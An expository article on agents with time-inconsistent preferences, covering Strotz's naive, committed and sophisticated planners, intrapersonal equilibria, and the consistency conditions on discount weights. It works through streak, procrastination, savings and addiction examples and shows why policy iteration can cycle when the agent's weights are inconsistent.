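# Agents that predict their own future choices: time inconsistency and multiple equilibria

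## What does it mean for an agent to play a game with its future selves?

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences when a plan that is best today stops being best later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. For example, someone may resolve in the morning to stay sober that evening, then drink without having learned anything new, because they value the drink more once it is within reach. Economists have studied these preferences since the 1950s. Mathematicians in stochastic control and computer scientists in reinforcement learning later took up the same problem in their own terms.

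Such an agent cannot assume that it will do what it now intends. To choose well, it has to predict its later actions, which will in turn depend on what it then predicts about even later actions. These interdependent choices form a game in which the agent at each moment of choice is a separate player. The agent's self-model is its prediction of its own later actions, whether explicit or built into its value estimates.

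### States, actions, rewards and weights

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with agents that learn from reward. At each time step, the agent is in some state, meaning everything about its situation that affects what can happen next. It takes an action, receives a reward (a number, the higher the better) and moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A history is the record of everything that has happened so far. A policy assigns an action to every possible history, even histories that would never arise if the agent followed the policy.

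Rewards come as a stream, and to rank policies the agent has to turn each stream into a single number. Write w(s, t) for the weight that the agent, standing at step s, gives to a reward r(t) at step t. The value of the stream at step s is then

V(s) = w(s, s)·r(s) + w(s, s+1)·r(s+1) + w(s, s+2)·r(s+2) + …

and where chance plays a part the agent takes the expected value. This weighting is discounting, since distant rewards usually weigh less. Exponential discounting, the textbook choice, gives a reward k steps ahead the weight δ^k, for some δ between 0 and 1. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives it the weight β·δ^k when k is 1 or more, and the weight 1 when the reward comes now; a β below 1 is a bias to the present. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, trace this form to work by Phelps and Pollak in 1968.

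With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, an agent values any future reward at half its size. If it can have 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 11, then on day 0 it values them at 5 and 7.5 and prefers to wait for the 15. On day 10 the smaller reward is immediate, so the values are 10 and 7.5, and the agent takes the 10. An exponential discounter cannot reverse its preference like this. If 15·δ exceeds 10, meaning δ is above two thirds, it prefers the 15 on every day up to day 10, because the passing of time multiplies both values by the same factor. Many people do reverse their preferences. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) cites the finding that people will choose $50 in three years and three weeks over $20 in three years, yet choose $20 now over $50 in three weeks.

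### Strotz's three responses

The economist Robert Strotz gave the problem its modern form in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period and may reconsider the plan at any date. He argued that inconsistency comes from discounting by distance from the present. If a man especially values champagne on his birthday because it is his birthday, the weight he gives that date stays the same as it approaches, whereas a weight based on how far away the date is will change. The relative importance of two dates may then change too.

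Strotz identified three ways a person might respond. The difference between them is clearer if the agent in the example can also take 6 on day 0, giving up the later choice between 10 and 15.

The naive agent wrongly expects to follow today's plan. It turns down the 6 because it expects to take the 15, which is worth 7.5 to it on day 0. On day 10 it takes the 10 instead, which was worth only 5 to it on day 0. Strotz called such a person a "spendthrift".

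The committed agent can bind its later choices. It also turns down the 6, but it prevents itself from taking the 10, so it gets the full 7.5. Strotz's examples of such binding include Christmas savings clubs and joining the army.

Often a person cannot bind himself to a plan. If he foresees his later choices, he may then reject every plan he knows he would abandon and look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", which Strotz called consistent planning. The sophisticated agent plans this way. It correctly predicts that on day 10 it would take the 10, worth 5 to it now, so it takes the 6. Lattimore and Hutter work through a similar case with different weights, in which the initial plan is worth 9, the naive outcome 5 and the sophisticated choice 8. The sophisticated agent therefore avoids part of the naive agent's loss, and an agent that could bind itself to the initial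 plan would avoid all of it.

### From one planner to many players

Strotz's mathematics for consistent planning was flawed. He concluded that the sophisticated agent behaves like an exponential discounter whose constant rate equals its true discount rate at the present instant. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, recounts that Pollak found the analysis defective in 1968. Attempts to correct it by Pollak, then by Peleg and Yaari in 1973 and Goldman in 1980, led to a long debate about equilibrium in games within one person, according to Tyson. Pollak apparently also introduced the terms "naive" and "sophisticated".

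In Peleg and Yaari's version, as Gul and Pesendorfer describe it, each decision period is a separate player, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The players share a past, but each applies its own weights and controls only one action. Strotz had already come close to this idea when he wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to a family of brothers in which the eldest allots the yearly income of an estate until he dies and the next brother takes over.

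Gul and Pesendorfer think we can explain commitment without assuming multiple selves. They consider someone who buys an illiquid asset to avoid spending the money next year. On the many-selves interpretation, this year's self gains at the expense of next year's. But the purchase also fits a person with one stable ranking who is tempted by available money and is better off in both years without it. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that no finite set of observed choices can distinguish Strotz's model from a suitable model of temptation. So for people, the game is only one possible interpretation of the behaviour, and the two interpretations differ on who benefits from a commitment. The difficulty is smaller for an artificial agent whose designer has written down the weights for every step, because the conflict between steps is then part of the specification.

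### Equilibrium

The standard test of whether a predicted policy would hold is the one-step deviation, in which the present self changes its own action and all later behaviour follows the policy. The test considers only these deviations because no self controls later actions. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no self gains by a one-step deviation after any history, including histories that the policy never produces. Those histories matter because a policy might deter today's self from lapsing by prescribing a penance after a lapse. If tomorrow's self would refuse to do the penance, the threat is empty and the policy fails the test, even though no lapse occurs under the policy.

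When a problem has a last step, backward induction finds such policies. You work out what the last self would do in every situation it might face, then what the self before it would do given that, and so on back to the present. The sophisticated agent who took the 6 reasoned this way.

A Markov equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current state. It is simpler to compute and to learn, and later selves cannot punish an earlier lapse unless the state records it.

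Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium exists if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations and gives vanishingly little weight to rewards in the far future. An equilibrium may not exist if the agent can look only at the current state and can't randomise. Consider an agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 facing a chore that gives a reward of −4 on the day it is done and 10 the day after. Doing it today is worth −4 + 4.5 = 0.5. If the agent expects to do it tomorrow, waiting is worth 2.25, so it waits. If it expects never to do it, waiting is worth 0, so it does the chore now. The state doesn't change until the chore is done, so the only fixed rules are "always act" and "always wait", and neither is an equilibrium. If the agent can randomise, there is an equilibrium in which it acts with probability 1/36 each day. Waiting is then also worth exactly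 0.5, so the agent has no reason to change those odds.

Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* that this kind of randomisation restores the existence of an equilibrium for general discount functions, in problems with finitely many states and suitably smooth rewards and transitions. They point out that an exponential discounter does not need to randomise, because some deterministic policy always does as well as any randomised one.

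### Which weights are consistent?

Strotz showed that if weights depend only on distance in time, exponential discounting alone keeps the agent to its plan. He called this the harmony case. Lattimore and Hutter drop the restriction to distance and let the agent use a fresh set of weights at every age, in a general reinforcement-learning setting where the environment may depend on the whole history. They count weights as time-consistent if, in every environment, the same policies are optimal at every step. Their criterion is that for each step s there must be a positive number α(s) such that

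w(s, t) = α(s)·w(1, t) for every t from s onwards.

In words, the weights at any age must be the original weights for the remaining dates, scaled up or down together.

One direction of the proof is easy, since multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the ranking of policies. For the other direction, suppose the agent at step 1 and the agent at step s disagree about the relative weight of two later dates, meaning the later date's weight divided by the earlier date's. If the choice is between a reward of r at the earlier date and a reward of 1 at the later one, and r lies between the two relative weights, one self will want to wait and the other will not. In the example with 10 and 15, r is 10/15, which lies between the ratio of 1 on day 0, when the agent weighs days 10 and 11 equally, and the ratio of 0.5 on day 10.

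Exponential discounting is consistent, and it is the only consistent form if weights depend only on how far away a reward is. In that case, tomorrow's self compares tomorrow with the day after exactly as today's self compares today with tomorrow. Consistency also requires today's self to agree with tomorrow's self about how tomorrow compares with the day after, so the weight must shrink by the same factor at each step. This argument doesn't apply if weights can depend on the agent's age. Any list of weights attached to calendar dates is then consistent, however irregular. Tyson gives the matching condition for continuous time, which is that the weight must be the product of one factor for the date of the reward and one for the date of evaluation.

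Lattimore and Hutter give the example of power discounting, in which step t has weight 1/t² regardless of the agent's age. A reward one step ahead counts for about 0.83 of an immediate reward at step 10, and about 0.98 at step 100. The agent grows steadily more patient, looking ahead over a span roughly proportional to its age. But it never revises a plan, because the relative weights of any two future steps, such as 100 and 101, stay the same as it ages.

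A small change in how an agent's horizon is defined can determine whether it follows its plan. Suppose that an agent can take a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, but can take only one of these rewards. An agent that cares equally about the first ten steps and not at all about later ones plans to wait until the tenth step, and does so, collecting 10/11. Another agent, at every step, cares only about that step and the next. It passes up 1/2 to take 2/3, then passes up 2/3 to take 3/4, and if it is naive it keeps waiting forever and collects nothing.

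That outcome is close to the worst that naivety can produce, and it requires weights that shift a great deal. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small shifts do limited harm. By the first self's standard, a naive agent loses at most the sum of the step-to-step changes in its weights, up to the point after which the remaining rewards are negligible. Rounding errors in an exponential discounter's weights, for instance, cannot cause a large loss.

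Besides discounting, inconsistency can also come from a mean-variance goal, under which an investor wants a high expected return with low variance. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, explain that variance is not linear in the probabilities, so a plan's value today is not a simple average of its values tomorrow. Inconsistency also arises when rewards depend on the state from which the agent evaluates them. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, give the examples of risk aversion that varies with present wealth and targets that move with the agent.

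### Departing from a plan and having several true predictions

Discussions of time inconsistency often confuse whether an agent departs from its plan with whether more than one prediction of its behaviour would come true if the agent made it.

The agent choosing between 10 and 15 shows that time inconsistency can occur without multiple equilibria. If the agent is naive, it departs from its plan, but the only correct prediction about day 10 is that it will take the 10. However inconsistent an agent's preferences are, backward induction gives a single answer if the problem has a last step and no self is ever indifferent between its options.

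A sophisticated agent never departs from its plan, since it adopts only plans that it will follow, but it may have several such plans to choose from. When there is no last step, backward induction has no starting point, and a self-model can be correct simply because every later self shares it. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent that looks two steps ahead at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on has exactly two subgame-perfect equilibria, with different rewards. Under their assumptions, if the weights were consistent, every subgame-perfect equilibrium would have the same value as the best policy. With inconsistent weights, the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the agent should expect itself to follow. Lattimore and Hutter found this question surprisingly little studied, and Asheim (1997) argues in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency* that consistent planning requires a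 solution concept stricter than subgame perfection.

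## How can one agent in one situation have two self-consistent ways to behave?

A small example with made-up numbers shows how two opposite predictions about the same agent can both come true.

### Keeping a streak

Suppose an agent is on a streak, such as a run of days without a cigarette. Each day it can keep the streak, for a reward of 0.2, or break it, for a reward of 0.5. Once the streak is broken, the agent can restart it, for a reward of −1, or do nothing, for a reward of 0. It discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, so it values a reward tomorrow at 0.45 times the same reward today.

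An agent that keeps the streak gives up 0.3 today, because it gets 0.2 instead of 0.5, but it starts tomorrow on a streak. Let V be the value of that start, counted from tomorrow with δ alone, so today's self values it at 0.45·V. If the agent will keep the streak forever, V is 0.2 + 0.9·0.2 + 0.81·0.2 + … = 2. If it will break the streak tomorrow and leave it broken, V is only 0.5.

An agent that expects to keep the streak values keeping it today at 0.2 + 0.45·2 = 1.1. Breaking it is worth 0.5, so the agent keeps it. An agent that expects to break the streak tomorrow values keeping it today at 0.2 + 0.45·0.5 = 0.425, which is less than 0.5, so it breaks the streak today. Either prediction comes true if the agent makes it. No self can gain by deviating from either policy for one step, and behaviour depends only on whether the streak is intact, so both policies are Markov equilibria.

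Every self does better if the agent keeps the streak. Each day's self then gets 1.1, whereas if the agent breaks it, the first self gets 0.5 and all the later ones get 0. Breaking the streak is an expectation trap, an equilibrium that lasts because the agent expects it, even though a better one is available in the same situation. Understanding the trap isn't enough to escape it, because today's self controls only today's action. If the agent will lapse tomorrow anyway, restraint today is worth 0.425, less than the 0.5 from lapsing now.

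The agent may also be unsure what it will do. If it expects to keep the streak with probability p each day, then V = p·(0.2 + 0.9·V) + (1 − p)·0.5, so

V = (0.5 − 0.3p) / (1 − 0.9p).

The agent is indifferent between keeping and breaking the streak when 0.45·V equals the cost of 0.3, which happens at V = 2/3 and p = 5/9. It keeps the streak if p is higher and breaks it if p is lower. Because the agent is indifferent at 5/9, keeping the streak with that probability is a third equilibrium, but it is fragile, since any small shift in the prediction makes one action strictly better.

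The trap depends on present bias. With β = 1, keeping the streak today and breaking it tomorrow is worth 0.2 + 0.9·0.5 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 for breaking it today. An agent that expected to break the streak tomorrow would therefore keep it today. It would face the same choice tomorrow and keep the streak again, so its expectation would be false. The bad equilibrium disappears, in line with Lattimore and Hutter's result that consistent weights give every subgame-perfect equilibrium the same value. With δ = 0.9, breaking the streak is an equilibrium if β is at most 2/3, and keeping it is an equilibrium if β is at least 1/6, so the agent has both equilibria between those values. Below 1/6, it gives the future so little weight that it breaks the streak whatever it predicts.

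Naivety keeps an agent on a streak it has already started. From today's point of view, the best plan is to keep the streak forever. The obvious alternative, breaking it today and restarting tomorrow, is worth only 0.86. The naive agent expects to follow the best plan, so it keeps the streak today. Tomorrow it reasons the same way, so its prediction turns out to be correct, though only by luck.

The agent does worse if illness or an accident breaks the streak. If it restarted today, it would lose 1 now and gain a future benefit it values at 0.45·2 = 0.9, for a net loss of 0.1. Restarting tomorrow looks better today, because its long-run value tomorrow is −1 + 0.9·2 = 0.8, which the agent values today at 0.45·0.8 = 0.36. So the naive agent plans to restart tomorrow, makes the same plan the next day, and never restarts. A sophisticated agent doesn't restart either, but it knows that it won't.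 An agent that could bind itself today to restart tomorrow would gain 0.36 by today's valuation.

The good equilibrium also requires that the streak have no known last day. On a last day the agent would break the streak, since breaking is worth 0.5 and keeping only 0.2. The day before, it would foresee this and value keeping at 0.425, so it would break the streak then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, however distant the last day is. A rule that accepts only those equilibria of the endless problem that are limits of equilibria in longer and longer finite problems would therefore select the trap.

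### Putting off a task

An agent that expects to make an effort later may also have less reason to make one now. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin study a person who must do an activity exactly once and chooses when. Suppose the activity lowers the agent's utility by 10 on the day it is done and brings a later benefit that shrinks by 4 for each day of delay. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the agent counts today's effort in full and halves everything later, including the loss from delay.

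Doing the task today then counts as a cost of 10, and doing it k days from now counts as 0.5·(10 + 4k), which is 7 for one day, 9 for two and 11 for three. Today's self therefore prefers to wait if a later self will do the task within two days, but would rather do it today than wait three.

An agent that always expects to do the task the next day will wait every day, so its prediction fails. It also can't correctly expect never to do the task, because the loss from delay would then grow without limit and it would do the task at once. It can correctly expect to do the task on every third day, such as days 3, 6, 9 and so on. On day 3, the next chance is three days away and counts as 11, so the agent does the task. If the task were still undone on day 4 or 5, the agent would wait for day 6. There are three such schedules, starting on day 1, 2 or 3, and nothing about the task favours one over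 another.

If the agent has to follow the same rule every day, it must randomise. Suppose it does the task with probability q each day. If it waits today, it expects to finish in 1/q days, so waiting counts as 0.5·(10 + 4/q). The agent is indifferent between waiting and doing the task today only when this equals 10, which happens at q = 0.4. The chore discussed earlier, which the agent did with probability 1/36 each day, has the same structure. An agent that could follow a calendar would do that chore every sixteenth day.

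The selves prefer different calendars, whereas in the streak example they all prefer the same equilibrium. On day 1 the agent wants to do the task on day 2, but on day 2 it wants to do it on day 3. None of the calendars is disastrous, though. An agent without present bias would do the task at once, at a cost of 10, and by its standard a two-day delay raises the cost to 18. The naive agent fares much worse, because every day it expects to do the task the next day and it never does. O'Donoghue and Rabin find more generally that when costs are immediate, a small present bias can do severe harm only to naive people.

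A deadline selects one of the three calendars, even though the agent finishes well before it. If the agent must do the task by day 10, it would wait on days 9 and 8 and do the task on day 7. The same pattern repeats back through day 4 to day 1, so the agent does the task on day 1. If the deadline moves to day 11, the days of action become 11, 8, 5 and 2, and the agent waits until day 2.

### Reinforcing and offsetting patterns

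The streak example is reinforcing because the more likely the agent thinks it is to keep the streak later, the more it gains by keeping the streak now. The task example is offsetting because the more likely the agent thinks it is to do the task later, the less reason it has to do the task now. When the players are different people, economists call the first case strategic complements and the second strategic substitutes.

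We can plot the agent's best probability of present effort (vertical axis) against its predicted probability of later effort (horizontal axis). The curve meets the diagonal where prediction and behaviour agree, and these points are the equilibria in which the probability of effort is the same at every date. For the streak, the curve stays at 0 until the prediction reaches 5/9, then jumps to 1, so it meets the diagonal at 0, 5/9 and 1. For the task, the curve starts at 1 and drops to 0 when the prediction reaches 0.4, so it meets the diagonal only at 0.4.

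The same reasoning applies whenever an agent repeatedly faces the same choice between two options. If the pattern is reinforcing, at least one deterministic equilibrium exists. If the agent does best to make no effort when it expects to make none later, "never" is an equilibrium. If it does best to make an effort even when it expects to make none later, it also does best to make one when it expects to keep doing so, and "always" is an equilibrium. "Never" and "always" can both be equilibria only if the prediction changes the best action, as it does with the streak. If the pattern is offsetting, there is one equilibrium that ignores the date, and it may require the agent to randomise. More equilibria appear only if the agent's behaviour depends on something else, such as the calendar. The distinction between reinforcing and offsetting patterns also affects what happens when an algorithm keeps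 revising its predictions.

A reinforcing pattern can do harm even when there is only one equilibrium. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when rewards are immediate, people act too soon, and that sophistication makes this worse. Suppose an agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 must drink a bottle of wine by day 4, and the wine would be worth 4 on day 1, 6 on day 2, 9 on day 3 and 14 on day 4. On day 3 the agent would prefer 9 now to 14 tomorrow, which it would value at 7. On day 2 a sophisticated agent would foresee drinking on day 3 if it waited, value that 9 at 4.5, and drink for 6 instead. On day 1 it foresees that it would drink on day 2, values that 6 at 3, and drinks immediately for 4.

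A naive agent thinks on day 1 that it can wait for the 14, which it values at 7 because of its present bias. It therefore turns down 4 on day 1 and 6 on day 2, then drinks the wine on day 3 for 9. The sophisticated agent gets less than half as much because each lapse it foresees gives it less reason to wait beforehand. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that with immediate rewards, a small present bias can severely harm only sophisticated people, the reverse of what they found for immediate costs.

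### Many ways to save

A decision about how much to save can also have many equilibria. *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* (Krusell and Smith, 1999; published in *Econometrica* in 2003) studies a consumer who lives forever and discounts quasi-hyperbolically. A consumer with wealth k has f(k) to divide between consumption now and wealth next period. There is no uncertainty, marginal utility falls as consumption rises, and f has constant or decreasing returns. The paper considers only equilibria in which saving depends on current wealth alone.

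Krusell and Smith find a continuum of self-consistent ways to behave when the horizon is infinite. Some lead to different levels of long-run wealth, and others reach the same level by different paths. In an abstract of the work, they write that they cannot rule out that two identical people in the same situation will decide differently. When the horizon is finite, the question of how a person will decide has a well-defined answer.

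Their theorem says that a level of wealth k* can be a resting point, where the consumer stays once it arrives, if the return on an extra unit of wealth there satisfies

1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ) < f′(k*) < 1/(βδ).

With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 a year, for example, the annual return has to lie between about 7.5% and 50%. If the consumer earns a fixed interest rate in that range, every level of wealth can be a resting point. As β approaches 1, the range shrinks to a single gross return, 1/δ.

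The saving rules that support these resting points look like staircases. Each step starts at one of a rising series of wealth levels, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, that approaches k*. A consumer whose wealth is at least s₀ but below s₁ saves exactly s₁, one whose wealth is at least s₁ but below s₂ saves exactly s₂, and so on. A consumer with wealth s₀ should therefore leave s₁ to its next self.

If the present self leaves slightly more than s₁, the next self is still on the same step, so it saves s₂ as before and consumes the extra. To the present self, each extra unit left is worth only βδf′(k*), which is below 1 because of the upper limit on the return. The present self therefore does not gain by leaving more.

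If the present self leaves slightly less than s₁, the next self falls to the step below and saves s₁ instead of s₂. Krusell and Smith choose the steps so that the next self, with exactly s₁, is indifferent between saving s₁ and saving s₂. The present self strictly prefers that the next self save s₂, because it discounts the period after next by δ relative to the next period, while the next self will discount it by βδ. The present self therefore leaves the full s₁. If β were 1, the two selves would agree, and the drop in the next self's saving would not deter the present self from leaving less.

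The equilibrium is Markov, but later selves can still respond to what an earlier self did, because it affects the wealth they inherit. Krusell and Smith suspect that the same construction works in many other problems, including fiscal and monetary policy when governments cannot commit to future decisions.

Cao and Werning (2018), however, in *Saving and Dissaving with Hyperbolic Discounting*, give conditions under which every Markov equilibrium has the consumer saving at all levels of wealth or dissaving at all levels. Which one depends on whether the interest rate exceeds a threshold set only by the consumer's impatience. Dong (2025), in *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, describes this as the threshold for an exponential discounter who gives the same total weight to the future. It is a gross return of 1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ), or an interest rate of about 7.5% in the example. Above the threshold,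 the consumer accumulates wealth without limit in every Markov equilibrium.

That threshold is also the lower end of the range in Krusell and Smith's theorem, so their resting points lie exactly where Cao and Werning's result, if its conditions hold, rules them out. The two results are compatible because Krusell and Smith prove their staircases optimal only over an interval of wealth around the resting point. Dong points out that these rules may not be equilibria over the whole range of wealth. This makes the continuum weaker evidence that a consumer who can reach any level of wealth might either save or dissave.

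Even so, the consumer's behaviour is not fully determined. Cao and Werning prove that their model always has an equilibrium and sometimes has several, so their predictions don't depend on there being only one. Their earlier paper, *Dynamic Savings Choices with Disagreements* (2016), shows that a consumer with hyperbolic discounting is a special case of a game among decision makers who rotate in and out of power and value spending more highly while in power.

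*Continuous Markov Equilibria with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* (Chatterjee and Eyigungor, 2015) models a consumer with constant income who can borrow up to a fixed limit. The interest rate exactly offsets δ, so an exponential discounter would hold its assets constant. The present-biased consumer never adds to its assets in any Markov equilibrium, because it would always gain by leaving the saving to its next self.

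Chatterjee and Eyigungor prove that no Markov equilibrium in this model has a continuous saving rule if the consumer's wealth, counting future income, cannot fall below some positive level. They assume that the consumer does not randomise and has a standard utility function with constant relative risk aversion. A consumer close to the debt limit runs its assets straight down to the limit. Under a continuous rule, a slightly richer one would do so in two periods. At some level of assets, the consumer would leave its next self the largest amount that the next self would still run straight down to the limit. If it left a little more, the next self would save some of the extra. The present self wants its successors to save, so it would jump to a higher level of saving, and the rule would not be continuous.

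These jumps can support resting points above the debt limit. At some level of assets, the consumer may be indifferent between staying there forever and running its assets down to the limit in two periods. It stays because if it let its assets fall even slightly, its next self would spend a great deal. For a richer consumer, that resting point acts as a new debt limit, which may support another resting point above it. Such points exist only for some parameter values.

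The result also explains why economists who solved these models numerically kept finding jagged saving rules with several resting points, even when they started the computation from a known smooth solution. They interpreted this as multiple equilibria. Chatterjee and Eyigungor point out that the computation uses a grid of wealth levels, which sets a minimum level of wealth. When that minimum is positive, every equilibrium has jumps. The smooth solution is an equilibrium only when wealth can get arbitrarily close to zero.

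Fair lotteries over next period's assets remove the jumps in the saving rule. At a jump, the consumer is indifferent between two levels of saving, and it would strictly prefer to consume an intermediate amount and let a lottery determine which level it gets. Chatterjee and Eyigungor prove that with such lotteries there is an equilibrium in which consumption and average saving change continuously with wealth. In their computations, the only remaining resting point is the debt limit, so the consumer loses the restraint that the jumps had provided.

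Dong applies the same approach to addiction, and the result resembles the streak example. The state is a stock of past consumption, which makes further consumption more tempting and lowers well-being. Some Markov equilibria contain a bright line, a level of the stock below which the consumer stays moderate and above which it relapses for good. In equilibria without a bright line, later selves eventually forgive small excesses, so the present self has little reason for restraint. Dong proves that in every equilibrium without a bright line, the consumer ends up consuming more than an exponential discounter with the same total weight on the future would. The proof assumes that the long-run discount factor δ is high enough and that some moderate level of consumption is ideal.

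If past consumption also raises temptation strongly enough, then for any equilibrium without a bright line, there is another with a bright line that is at least as good for every self and strictly better for some. This holds for stocks around or above the line. The equilibria without a line are then expectation traps in a much richer model than the streak. Dong adds that Krusell and Smith's staircases contain no bright lines and can be improved on in the same way. This kind of bright line depends only on the current stock, unlike personal rules that depend on the agent's whole history.

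### When an equilibrium exists

As in the chore example, an offsetting pattern can leave an agent without a deterministic Markov equilibrium. Chatterjee and Eyigungor credit Peleg and Yaari with showing in 1973 that an equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist when preferences are time-inconsistent.

Bayraktar and colleagues give an example in continuous time with two states. In state 2, the agent always does best to move back to state 1 at the highest rate. In state 1, it does best either to move to state 2 at the highest rate or to stay put. Moving at the highest rate is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 0.875. If the agent expects to stay put whenever it is in state 1, the gain from moving is about 0.880, so it moves. If it expects to move, the gain is about 0.871, so it stays. Neither deterministic rule is therefore self-consistent.

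To prove that randomisation solves this problem, Bayraktar and colleagues first add to the agent's goal a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the agent spreads its choices. For any prediction of later behaviour, each self then has exactly one best way to randomise, and that best response varies continuously with the prediction. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that some prediction matches the best response to it. As the bonus shrinks to zero, the equilibria of the altered problems lead to an equilibrium of the original one.

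The theorem assumes finitely many states, smooth rewards and transitions, a finite total of discounted rewards, and a continuous range of actions. It still applies to a choice between two options if we treat the probability of choosing each option as the action.

Randomising is unnecessary in some problems. Bayraktar and colleagues consider an agent that directly chooses its transition probabilities from a convex set, meaning that any average of two available choices is also available. They show that if the reward from an average is at least the average of the rewards, the agent can replace any randomised equilibrium with a deterministic one of equal value by choosing the average action. This doesn't work for the agent with the one-off task, because it can't half do the task.

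Bayraktar and colleagues report a stronger result by Jaśkiewicz and Nowak for quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Even with very general sets of states, there is an equilibrium in which the agent randomises between at most two actions in any state. Under further conditions that rule out concentrated probabilities, the agent doesn't need to randomise at all. The proof rewrites the problem in terms of an exponential discounter's problem, which is not easy to do for other forms of discounting.

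More recent work extends the method of the shrinking bonus. *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that randomised equilibria exist in continuous-time models where the state moves partly at random, assuming that the agent's action affects the average direction of movement but not the amount of noise. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) allows an infinite list of states, unbounded rewards, and rewards that depend on the date and state from which the agent evaluates them. But it requires limits on how fast rewards grow along the list and on how strongly the agent's actions can push the state further along the list.

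Cao and Wang also prove that if discounting is strong enough, the problem with an entropy bonus has only one equilibrium. When the agent gives the future little weight, a change in its prediction barely changes its best response, so two different predictions can't both come true if the agent acts on them. Their bound contains the inverse of the bonus's size, so a smaller bonus requires stronger discounting. The proof does not establish uniqueness for the original problem, which has no bonus.

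## Do reinforcement-learning algorithms reach such an equilibrium?

Even when an equilibrium is known to exist, an agent needs a way to find it. The natural method is to start with any prediction, work out the best response to it, make that response the new prediction, and repeat. Policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning procedure, works this way and always reaches an optimal policy when the agent's weights are consistent. When they are inconsistent, it can settle on a poor equilibrium or keep cycling through the same policies, even if there is only one equilibrium.

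### Why policy iteration works with consistent weights

Let W(s) be the value to an exponential discounter of following a policy π from state s. It satisfies

W(s) = r(s, π(s)) + δ·E[W(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the expected value. Each round of policy iteration first evaluates the current policy by solving this equation for every state. Then, in each state, it picks the action a that maximises r(s, a) + δ·E[W(s′)], which is the best present action if the agent will follow π afterwards. Together these actions form the next policy.

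No state loses value in any round. If the agent uses the new policy for one step and then returns to π, it does at least as well as under π, because the new actions maximise exactly this value. If it uses the new policy for two steps, tomorrow's self does at least as well as under π for the same reason. Today's self values everything from tomorrow onwards at δ times what tomorrow's self does, so it rates two steps of the new policy at least as highly as one. The same argument extends to any number of steps and, in the limit, to using the new policy forever.

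With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies. Policy iteration never returns to a policy it has improved on, so it must eventually stop. It stops only at a policy that no one-step deviation improves, and with consistent weights such a policy is optimal.

### What goes wrong when the evaluator changes

A sophisticated agent can go through the same two steps with its own weights. Write d(k) for the weight it gives to a reward k steps ahead. It first evaluates the predicted policy from each possible state tomorrow, using today's weights:

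C(s′) = expected value of d(1)·r(1) + d(2)·r(2) + d(3)·r(3) + …,

where r(k) is the reward k steps from today. It then chooses today's action to maximise r(s, a) + E[C(s′)]. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, C(s′) is just βδ·W(s′), so the only change to ordinary policy iteration is the factor β in the second step.

If a round leaves the policy unchanged, no self can gain by a one-step deviation, so the policy is a Markov equilibrium. But a round is no longer guaranteed to improve the policy. For the chore discussed earlier, waiting is the best response to "always act" and acting is the best response to "always wait", so the update alternates between the two policies forever. When it replaces "always act" with "always wait", each self expects to gain by waiting if later selves act, but they all wait, so each gets 0 instead of 0.5.

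The proof fails at the step that requires today's self to agree with tomorrow's. If today's self waits and tomorrow's self acts, today's self gets 2.25. Tomorrow's self would also gain by waiting a day, but that second delay reduces what today's self gets to about 2.03.

The same failure occurs with other sources of inconsistency. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) cites a counterexample that Sobel published in 1982 for a goal that depends on variance. One policy may be at least as good as another from every state, yet taking some action and then following the first policy can be worse than taking the same action and then following the second.

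### Computing the first self's plan instead

According to Cao and Wang, most reinforcement-learning algorithms for hyperbolic and other non-exponential discounting avoid the difficulty by computing the plan that is best for the present self, without accounting for what later selves will want. The result is a plan for an agent that is committed to following it.

For quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the plan is simple. *Teaching Precommitted Agents* (Eshwar, 2025) proves that the agent should choose its first action to maximise r(s, a) + βδ·E[W*(s′)], where W* is the best value an exponential discounter could get, and then behave like that exponential discounter forever. This is because present bias affects only the comparison between today and everything later, so today's self compares later dates with each other using δ alone. For the chore, the plan is to wait today and act tomorrow.

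Eshwar also gives a learning rule for this plan that needs only sampled rewards and transitions. It extends Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. The agent keeps two such estimates, Z and Q, and after each sample moves them by a step of size α:

Z(s, a) ← Z(s, a) + α·[r + δ·max Z(s′, b) − Z(s, a)]

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[(1 − β)·r + β·Z(s, a) − Q(s, a)]

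The maximum is over next actions b. The first line is ordinary Q-learning for an exponential discounter. The second line multiplies all the rewards in Z by β, then restores today's reward to full weight. Eshwar proves that the method converges when there are finitely many states and actions. This is unsurprising, since the first line doesn't depend on the second and has a single correct answer.

The plan is of little use to an agent that can't bind itself to it. If the agent recomputed the plan the next day, it would again find that it should wait a day and then act. The naive agent recomputes the plan every day and takes only the first step, so it never does the chore.

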